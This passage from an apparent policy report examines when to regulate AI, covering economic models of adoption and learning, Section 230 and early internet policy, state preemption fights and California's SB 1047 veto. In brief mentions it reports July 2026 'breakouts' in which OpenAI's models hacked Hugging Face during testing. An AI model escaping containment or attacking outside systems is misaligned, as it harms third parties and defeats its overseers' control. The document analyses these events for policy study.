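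The paradox does not hold for roughly the first 20 years, when a faster-growing technology should be used in more sectors because it overtakes the old one sooner. It also does not hold in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, since faster growth always favours faster adoption there. Rapid progress is therefore a reason for restraint only if the potential damage is large, hard to escape and likely to grow as the technology improves.

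The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and the inputs are old. The growth rates come from a 2023 forecast of what AI and other automation would add to American growth by 2040. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed the 20-year average wait and the one-half chance of being trapped. The wait greatly affects the results, because if a disaster would typically arrive within five years, full adoption would take about 21 years in the slower-growth case and 25 in the faster one. Because new models come out every few months, some dangers could well become apparent that quickly.

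In this model, companies adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that badly damages democracy, so one of the most dangerous uses could spread first. A uniform tax would slow adoption in every sector without correcting the order. Where the government cannot tax each sector differently, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm.

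### Learning by using the technology

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may have to use AI widely before they can discover its harms. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that uses AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that full use of AI brings benefits of 1 in each period and has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. Benefits in the second period count for 90% as much as those in the first. Full use now has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a government that ignored learning would refuse it. But full use also reveals whether AI is harmful. If society can then stop using AI that proves harmful, it has a 60% chance of gaining another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.54 today. Adopting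 at once is therefore worth 0.34, while waiting is worth nothing because nobody learns anything.

If society cannot stop using AI once it has adopted it, the same figures imply that the government should instead reject AI at a 40% chance of harm. At 35%, it should allow AI in about 46% of the economy in the first period, and at 30%, in about 59%. A government that could not learn about the risk would allow no AI at 35% and full use at 30%. Learning by doing thus makes an optimistic government more cautious about adopting AI permanently, and may persuade a mildly pessimistic one to try it on a limited scale.

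Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning" and accepts that it suits some harms. Regulators can test drugs and building materials before the public uses them. But it is much harder to learn in a laboratory how people will change their behaviour. For example, generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them better ways to learn.

Frontier AI involves both kinds of harm. Before releasing a model, developers can test whether it gives useful help with a biological weapon, but they cannot test its effect on an election in the same way. The July 2026 breakouts at OpenAI and other companies fit neither kind well, because people learned about the danger without a public release, but the testing itself caused the harm.

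Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a limited release, in which a developer gives a system to some users to find out what it does. More users make the trial more likely to reveal this, but each extra user adds less to the chance. If a trial with a million users were certain to reveal what the system does, and the chance rose with the square root of the number of users, 10,000 users would give a 10% chance and 250,000 would give 50%. The economists cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example.

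In their model, developers release systems too widely in the first period because they ignore most of the harm to other people and underestimate how likely harm is. Taxing the harm after it happens does not fully solve the problem, because an optimistic developer expects to pay very little. To set the right tax in advance, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

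Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or only to a limited group. After a limited release, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This works in their model even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) favoured combining mandatory tests with liability for harm. They have since kept the tests and replaced liability with approval.

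Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to liability. He finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because companies then take possible harm into account without giving up a useful technology. This result depends on companies judging the risk about as well as society does and being able to pay. Both assumptions are reasonable for many ordinary harms, but no company could pay for a catastrophe.

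One weakness of the two-stage rule is that it requires a power to block models, which no American legislature has granted, and officials who can interpret the results. Guerreiro and colleagues also treat an irreversible release as a choice between allowing and forbidding it, with no role for a trial. That seems too crude, since a small irreversible release can still inform a decision about a larger one. But the two-way choice is about right for published model weights, because a single copy can spread everywhere.

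### Adaptive speed limits

A regulator may not know what a developer has learned, or even how it learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show that this can be dangerous if the developer is more eager for the technology than society is. Each month without a disaster may make the developer just confident enough to continue when society, given the same evidence, would want to stop, which they call "weak optimism". They propose a fixed limit on how far the developer can go, with no extra tax on development below it.

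Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), allows for learning by waiting and by doing at the same time. It proposes an adaptive speed limit, which sets the highest level the technology may reach in each period. The regulator revises later limits as it learns. If an index of AI development stands at 10, the regulator might allow 12 this year, then 15 next year if the evidence is reassuring, or keep the limit at 12 if it is not. The developer may stay below the limit but may not exceed it. The index could measure how powerful the technology is or how widely people use it.

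The regulator sets the limit by working out how fast it would move if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The first theorem is that no other system of taxes and limits gives society a better worst-case guarantee. The guarantee covers every way the developer might learn, provided the developer knows at least as much as the regulator. It also covers a range of preferences, as long as the developer is at least as willing to gamble as society.

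If the developer goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen. If the developer goes more slowly, it has either learned something discouraging or decided that more information is worth waiting for. The developer is keener than society to move fast, so when it wants to slow down, society should want to as well. A tax on development would muddle this signal, because the developer might slow down only to save money.

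The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then among policies with this guarantee the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace. Suppose a regulator used the same limit but promised a reward for reaching it. Once development was under way, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward, because the developer would then be more willing to stop after bad news. A developer that foresaw this would not believe the promise. The adaptive limit needs no such promise, because it is what the regulator would choose in each period given the latest evidence.

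This helps governments that cannot bind their successors, but it does not solve Collingridge's power problem, because the theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same. A government that came to depend on the industry, or lost an election to the industry's allies, might well want a different limit. The model also assumes a single developer and a regulator that can measure and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

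Their June 2026 version also says that more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm, and that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Under an adaptive limit, a regulator would consider such an incident when setting the next level.

### Safety research and rival companies

Delay can also give researchers time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a government could keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying any stage of AI development by more than a year. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. That would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company devoted all its computing to safety.

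Development would take 18 months at full speed, so the one-year limit on delay allows 30 months in total. Safety research would therefore have to be at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity in these terms. His figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also points out that slowing down adds a risk, because a dangerous model already in use remains a danger for longer.

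Competition makes it harder to slow down voluntarily. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that both risk ending their industry by pushing the technology further. Once the risk is high enough, each would like to stop, but only if the other does too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point. If they find out after too long a delay, they may race until disaster. They always race until disaster when they have little trust in each other's rationality.

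A law that made large training runs visible could help companies stop together, but improving visibility only partly could make matters worse. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection may tempt each company to wait until it has seen the other stop. This risk is a reason to make monitoring fast and reliable rather than to go without it.

### How a weak safety rule can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can reduce safety if it covers the wrong company, so starting with one while officials learn may not be safe. In the paper's model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist adapts it, perhaps for hospitals. They share the revenue, and the regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

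In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25 without regulation, for a total of 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist will have to supply all of it. Final safety then falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero.

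A lower minimum can reduce safety further. At 0.38, the developer still earns more by adding nothing, so final safety falls to 0.38. Below 0.375, the rule has no effect because the developer earns more by contributing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share.

Setting minimums for both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, final safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each benefits from the other's effort, but neither can rely on that effort without the law. This result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If they paid nothing extra, neither company would add any safety voluntarily, so a weak minimum could not make things worse.

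The model doesn't include learning or timing, but it suggests that a modest early law may not be a harmless first step. California's and New York's laws place duties on the developers of frontier models, so they avoid the mistake that Laufer and colleagues describe. A state that regulated only the hospitals or employers that use AI would be at greater risk of making it.

### From adoption to statutes

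The models of learning have more conclusions in common than their policy advice suggests. Companies that bear only part of the harm tend to move faster than society would like. Large, irreversible steps deserve more caution than small or temporary ones. Better information is valuable whether it comes from a laboratory or ordinary use.

The biggest disagreement, between Acemoglu and Lensman on one side and Gans on the other, comes from whether people learn about AI's risks without adopting it or by using it. The disagreement over liability is mainly about whether developers underestimate the risk and can pay for the harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't need to choose between the two kinds of learning, but only because they assume a regulator that can enforce a limit on development.

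These economists model how quickly AI spreads or advances, not when a law is passed. Companies will not hold back for decades by themselves, so the slow adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model would need an early law that officials relaxed over time. A speed limit also has to be in force before the technology exceeds it. Gans's case for rapid adoption is more compatible with a late law, but it depends on the government being able to act once it discovers harm. In the example with a 40% chance of harm, adopting at once is worthwhile only if there is at least a 53% chance that the government could stop the harmful use.

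Gans also assumes that the government sees any signal of harm that appears. Without a duty to report incidents, legislators may find out very little of what companies learn from rapid adoption, so such a duty makes sense even to someone who wants AI to spread quickly.

The models are most useful for judging laws that would change the pace of AI, such as a limit on training or a power to block releases. A law requiring companies to publish a safety framework hardly affects how fast AI spreads, so a 40-year adoption path has almost no bearing on when to pass it. The models also leave out the time it takes to write a law and the chance that its definitions will soon be out of date.

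## Early internet policy and Section 230 as a precedent

American politicians who argue about when to regulate AI are more likely to cite the early internet than an economic model. In the 1990s the federal government mostly chose forbearance, meaning it deliberately held off regulating a new industry. Some now consider that choice a great success, while others think it left Congress unable to deal with the harm that followed.

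### What the government decided

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) addressed a legal risk that came with voluntary safety work. In 1991 a federal court ruled that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, was not liable for defamatory material it knew nothing about. In 1995 a New York court treated a rival, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because it tried to screen them. A company that moderated its message boards therefore took a bigger legal risk than one that left them unmoderated.

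Congress responded with two protections. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The person who wrote the material can still be sued, and the immunity has never covered federal crimes or copyright.

*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) made the immunity very broad. Anonymous messages on AOL advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. He received many abusive calls, including death threats. Zeran argued that AOL should at least be liable once he had told it about the messages. A federal appeals court disagreed, reasoning that services would otherwise delete almost anything somebody complained about. Other courts followed, so a service could usually ignore a warning about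 an unlawful post without becoming liable for it.

Section 230 is therefore an example of early legislation rather than of waiting. If Congress had waited, judges could have kept applying ordinary law to new facts, as they had begun to do with CompuServe and Prodigy. Congress cut that process short by granting an immunity. Like other early laws, Section 230 suffered from the information problem, because legislators in 1996 were thinking about message boards, not software that chooses what billions of people see.

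The Clinton White House came closer to forbearance in its July 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It wanted the private sector to lead and governments to encourage self-regulation. Business models were changing so fast, it argued, that rules would probably be out of date by the time governments enacted them, especially rules written for a particular technology. President Clinton told federal agencies to follow these principles, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), reported that his adviser Ira Magaziner described the Framework as a commitment by government not to act.

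But the Framework also argued for acting early. It called for countries to agree quickly to keep the internet free of tariffs, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". The administration understood that taxes and regulations could become entrenched and hard to remove, but it expected competition to keep companies in check.

### A temporary tax ban becomes permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access. It also barred them from taxing an online purchase more heavily than the same purchase in a shop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions before Congress made the ban permanent.

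| Year | New end date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | October 2001 | Original ban |
| 2001 | November 2003 | None |
| 2004 | November 2007 | Added broadband over phone lines; excluded internet phone calls |
| 2007 | November 2014 | Ended protection for states that had dropped their old taxes |
| 2014 (twice) | December 2014, then October 2015 | None |
| 2015 (three times) | 11 December 2015, 22 December 2015, then October 2016 | None |
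| 2016 | Permanent | Set June 2020 as the end of the remaining state taxes |

The end date did some good at first. Some states had taxed broadband over phone lines by calling it a telecommunications service, and Congress used the 2004 renewal to settle whether they could. By 2014 Congress was simply adding short extensions to spending bills, one for only 11 days. The permanent ban passed as part of a trade bill, which the Senate approved 75 to 20, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes* (2016).

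By then the original reason for the ban, to protect an infant industry, had largely gone. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey in which only about 6% of people who did not use the internet gave cost as the reason. It also cites an estimate that the ban could cost states and cities up to $6.5 billion a year, although that assumes all of them would have taxed internet access. The ban was hard to oppose because ending it would have looked like a tax rise on nearly every household. Seven states still had an old tax to defend, down from 13.

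### The case that restraint worked

Adam Thierer, the policy writer who welcomed the shift towards soft law, calls American internet policy one of the greatest policy successes of our lifetimes. He told Congress in May 2025 that the internet had been "born free", while Europe had ruined its own digital industry with regulation. He cited official 2022 figures that put the American digital economy at over $4 trillion in gross output and 8.9 million jobs. In a post for the Technology Liberation Front, Thierer treated Collingridge's dilemma as an implicit argument for controlling technologies early, though Collingridge himself preferred decisions that people could correct.

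The industry's size is weak evidence about what caused its growth. The official figures include hardware and telecommunications, which hardly depend on Section 230. The United States also had a huge single market, plentiful venture capital and a long lead in computing. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has credited light regulation with five straight years of record productivity gains and investment growth by 2000, but those five years began well before the tax ban. Online shops probably got their main tax advantage from *Quill*, a 1992 Supreme Court decision, rather than from the ban. *Quill* stopped states from making a retailer collect sales tax unless it had a physical presence in the state.

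Daphne Keller, a Stanford lawyer who used to work for Google, makes a more precise argument in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of a Senate hearing held for Section 230's thirtieth anniversary. She expects platforms that risk being sued over users' posts to remove lawful speech, because checking each complaint costs more than deleting the post. Copyright law provides good evidence for this, since platforms already receive huge numbers of false copyright complaints and often comply. She also thinks that giants could survive years of lawsuits but smaller rivals could not, citing Veoh, a video site similar to YouTube that won its case but went bankrupt. Veoh's case was about copyright, which Section 230 doesn't cover, but it shows that a legal defence may come too late for a small company that has to pay for years of litigation first.

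The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Thierer's. Section 230 probably made it much easier to run a website that hosts other people's posts. Nobody has shown how much of the wider digital economy would not have developed under a different rule, such as one that required services to act on credible warnings.

### The case that reform came too late

Brad Carson, a former congressman, now leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI regulation. He told the same hearing that there are two accounts of what went wrong with Section 230. In one, Congress fixed the law too early, when it should have let the courts work it out case by case. In the other, the statute was reasonable but judges stretched it to cover algorithms and product design. Either way, he said, families whose children had come to harm online often had little recourse. Carson calls Section 230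 a "Meta law", meaning one that settles who will govern an industry. He thinks the first such law often becomes the last major one, because it determines who has the power to resist later changes.

Congress has found Section 230 hard to change. In March 2023, Senator Dick Durbin said the two parties seemed to be reaching a consensus that something had to change, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of another hearing. Three years later, Lima-Strong found little or no sign of agreement on what to change. The courts have been reluctant to step in. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that appeals courts had unanimously accepted a broad reading of the law, and he suggested leaving any change to Congress, according to *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*. The Supreme Court then decided the case without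 ruling on Section 230.

Besides industry lobbying, another explanation for the deadlock is that reformers disagree about what platforms should do. Cruz wants them to leave more lawful speech up, while many Democrats want them to do more about harmful material, so a reform that satisfies one side may alarm the other. Senators from both parties now doubt that full repeal would help. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre, pointed out that the Constitution would protect much of the most hateful and sensational speech even if Section 230 were repealed.

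Congress has narrowed the immunity only once, in 2018, with a law known as FOSTA. It allowed states to prosecute websites, and victims to sue them, in certain sex-trafficking cases. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site. Reform was possible because the harm was vivid and a trade group that included Google and Facebook dropped its opposition after changes to the bill. The Senate passed it 97 to 2.

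FOSTA's results were poor. Federal authorities seized Backpage a few days before the president signed the law, using older laws that Section 230 had never blocked. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements to avoid the new legal risk. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision. It also found that similar sites had moved overseas, which made evidence harder to gather. Congress knew far more about the internet in 2018 than in 1996, but it badly misjudged how websites would respond.

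Section 230 has also proved less rigid than Carson suggests. Courts have increasingly allowed lawsuits over a company's own product design. For example, bereaved parents sued the maker of Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving, and in 2021 an appeals court let the case proceed. Congress has also worked around the immunity with the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent but does not amend Section 230. So correction was possible, but the Snapchat ruling came more than twenty years after *Zeran*.

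### How both readings entered the AI debate

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media". He called for safeguards before the risks of AI became real, including duties to test systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He also listed Section 230 among the mistakes to avoid. At a later hearing, he said the mistake on social media was "to delay and disregard the danger" (Senator Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*).

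Blumenthal was combining two different errors by Congress, which passed an immunity early and then failed to pass protections later. Someone who regrets only the immunity might be content to leave AI to the courts, while someone who regrets the later inaction would want new duties. Blumenthal wanted both lawsuits and new duties. In 2023, he and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230 (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*), but it did not become law.

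The favourable reading led to a much more ambitious proposal. In May 2024 Thierer suggested a "learning period" in which Congress would limit new AI rules, and cited the 1998 tax ban as a model. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year version into a budget bill, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*. The bill would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI models or automated decision systems, an example of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Cruz supported the idea in the Senate and said that Congress had enacted a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" in 1998, though the original ban lasted three years.

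The two measures also differed in scope. The 1998 law covered only certain taxes, as Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for the House Energy and Commerce Hearing* objected. It also let states keep their existing internet access taxes, while the 2025 text would have suspended existing state AI laws. Thierer replied that ordinary consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would still apply. That is a fair answer for familiar harms, but those laws do not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before anyone is hurt.

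Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a priority, and White House advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Governors of both parties objected. The moratorium's backers softened it by making it a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator, agreed to a compromise with Cruz but abandoned it within a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

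Blackburn based her explanation on the unfavourable reading of internet policy. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said in a speech quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She pointed out that Congress had not passed an online privacy law but states had acted. The 99 to 1 vote is weaker evidence of agreement than the margin suggests, because senators who liked the idea had little reason to defend it once the compromise had collapsed.

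President Trump tried another route in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety and some other subjects.

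An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not stop New York and Illinois from completing theirs in 2026. Members of Congress have since returned to preemption, including in a House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Carson told the Senate that blocking state laws without a federal replacement would repeat the error of Section 230. He is right that such preemption, like Section 230, would stop other institutions from responding while Congress does nothing. But preemption would not by itself protect AI companies from every lawsuit, so its effect would depend on which state laws it displaced.

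### How well the comparison fits

Section 230 mainly concerns harm that starts with someone other than the platform. If a user posts a libel, the victim can sue the user, though the user may be hard to find. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, no outside author was to blame. A criminal who uses a model to plan an attack is more like a platform's user, but the developer still trained the model and chose its safeguards. The case for immunity is therefore weaker for AI developers than it was for message boards.

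The possible harms also differ. Social media has been part of terrible events in many families' lives, including deaths that no later law can reverse. But these harms built up across many users over years, so Congress had repeated chances to act. Some AI harms will be like that, but others, such as an attack planned with the help of a model whose weights anyone can download, could be sudden and very large. Winter and Bullock think the hands-off internet policy has held up fairly well, but they observe that people who want to leave AI to the market usually assume, at least tacitly, that it will not become extremely powerful.

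The industry has also changed. In 1996, supporters of Section 230 could reasonably say they were protecting young companies. Blumenthal thinks that argument no longer holds even for social media. "Nobody is forever young," he said in 2023, Gizmodo reported. The leading AI developers were already enormous when Congress considered the ten-year moratorium. Start-ups still have a good case for protection from fifty sets of rules, but a size threshold can provide it without suspending every state's laws.

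These differences make the internet a weaker precedent for broad immunity or a long ban on state laws. They are much weaker evidence that Congress should impose strict duties early, since its attempts to do so with the internet had mixed results. The Communications Decency Act also made it a crime to expose minors to indecent material online, and the Supreme Court struck that part down in 1997 because it restricted too much lawful speech. But a 1998 law that requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting young children's data is still in force.

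### Does Section 230 cover AI output?

Section 230's immunity applies only to information from "another information content provider", and the statute counts anyone who helped create or develop the information as a provider. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that it "will not be a defense" for content that ChatGPT creates, according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during the *Gonzalez* argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the immunity covers AI-generated content.

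Two rulings by the same Californian judge on 24 March 2026, both about Facebook advertisements for fraudulent share schemes, suggest that Section 230 may not cover content that a platform's own AI helps create. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images, and the judge refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements written by the fraudsters, and the judge held that Section 230 protected the company. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* investors still lost in June, because a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims.

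Another ruling from the same court, *Ryan v. X* (2024), found that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. Courts therefore seem to ask whether AI created the disputed content or only sorted it. These are early decisions by trial judges, and the judge in *Bouck* had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity at this stage of a case.

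The best-known chatbot lawsuit left open how Section 230 applies to chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot, killed himself. The judge let the case proceed and said she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, according to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Her ruling addressed the First Amendment, not Section 230. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), so no appeals court will review the ruling.

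AI developers therefore have much less protection from lawsuits than online platforms had after *Zeran*. If Congress does nothing, judges can keep developing the law case by case, but lawsuits normally come after the harm, and fear of them can discourage safety work. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the judge in the Garcia case took concerns raised by Google employees in 2021 as support for the claim that Google knew the product was defective. A developer might conclude that it is safer not to look for problems, much as Prodigy's rivals could conclude that it was safer not to moderate. A legal duty to test would take away that choice, and Congress could impose that duty without giving developers immunity for the harm their models cause.

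## Timing arguments in the veto of California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers test their largest models for catastrophic dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because he thought the evidence did not yet support it. He asked a group of experts for advice and, exactly a year later, signed a milder law, SB 53. Comparing the two decisions shows roughly what a state gains and loses by waiting.

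### What the bill required

The final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered large-scale fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that cost more than $10 million. Most of its duties would have begun in January 2025.

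Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to secure a covered model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol before training it. The protocol was much like the voluntary frameworks some companies already had, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes committed by a model acting largely on its own; or something of similar gravity. The developer could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. The developer did not need official permission, but it had to take reasonable care, and a court might later decide that it had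 not.

The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and to hire outside auditors every year starting in 2026. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold by 2027 and every year after that, but it could not have changed the $100 million minimum.

### The retreat from enforcement before harm

An earlier version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June, gave the state more control. It created a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers and required protocols to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been hurt.

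In a July letter, Anthropic (2024) objected that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to enforce them this way. The company's leaders had spent months on its own safety policy, but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic called such policies "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor policies. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a protocol but let the company decide its content. Before any harm, officials would act only against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a company with a weak protocol would be more likely to be liable.

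The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted much of this in August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks to an existing agency. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, because they might not yet know which tests they would need.

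These changes eased the information problem, since legislators no longer had to know which safeguards worked. But deterrence is weak against a catastrophe that no company could pay for. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million if that compute cost $100 million. The amendments also meant that a developer that never published its protocol could face a court order, but usually no fine unless harm or an imminent threat followed.

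One change made the bill stricter by starting outside audits in 2026, after the June version had put them off until 2028. The attorney general could still ask a court to intervene before any harm had occurred.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) said he did not want a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, meaning a study of how they were developing. He also said that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology, and that ways of dealing with catastrophic risk were changing fast.

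A study of AI's trajectory could help legislators decide which dangers were close and where to set a threshold. Such a study matters a great deal for a ban on releasing dangerous models, but hardly at all for a duty to publish a protocol. Newsom did not say how much evidence would be enough. He did mention signing more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI, which suggests he would legislate on familiar harms immediately and study the others first. The problem is that a catastrophe becomes a known risk, in his sense, only after something has gone badly wrong or nearly has.

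The complaint that the bill could not keep pace with the technology was partly fair. Much of the bill could adapt, since companies would write their own protocols and review them every year, and an agency could revise the compute threshold. But the agency could not change the $100 million minimum training cost, and DeepSeek soon released capable models that reportedly cost less than that to train.

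Newsom's other main objections were about scope. He thought the bill should consider how people used a model, for example whether they used it to make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. He also feared that the bill would give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller models, which it didn't cover but which might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. Delay would not fix either problem, since a bill that regulated only large models would have the same gap in 2030 and lawmakers would have to broaden it to close the gap.

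He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe," and he called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. So he wanted a law at some point after better evidence and before a catastrophe, but he gave no way of telling when that point had come.

Senator Scott Wiener found the veto message contradictory. In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that Newsom thought the bill both too weak and too strong, and the risks both urgent and a reason for caution. He also wished the governor's office had raised its criticisms while legislators could still change the text. The timing mattered because a California governor can strike individual spending items from a bill but not individual duties, so Newsom could not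 keep the publication duty and veto the rest.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were his real ones. Weeks earlier, Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect", but his veto message criticised it for sparing smaller models. Mowshowitz thought a broader bill would have been even less likely to survive, and he suspected the veto was due to lobbying, concern for the industry or presidential ambitions. He is probably right about the broader bill, but we can't tell from the message which of those motives mattered.

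Mowshowitz also argued that regulating uses would not prevent catastrophes, because people can put a capable general-purpose model to any use once it is available. This argument is strong when the danger is that someone will use a model to make a weapon, and stronger if the developer has published the weights. It is weaker when a small model makes mistakes with medical records, because rules for hospitals could address those mistakes.

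### Too early, too late or the wrong government

Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren, then the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued that the bill was premature. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill depended on were badly underdeveloped. Developers had no standard test for whether a model could cause critical harm, so she doubted that a duty based on such a judgement would protect anyone. She asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the bill's requirements premature.

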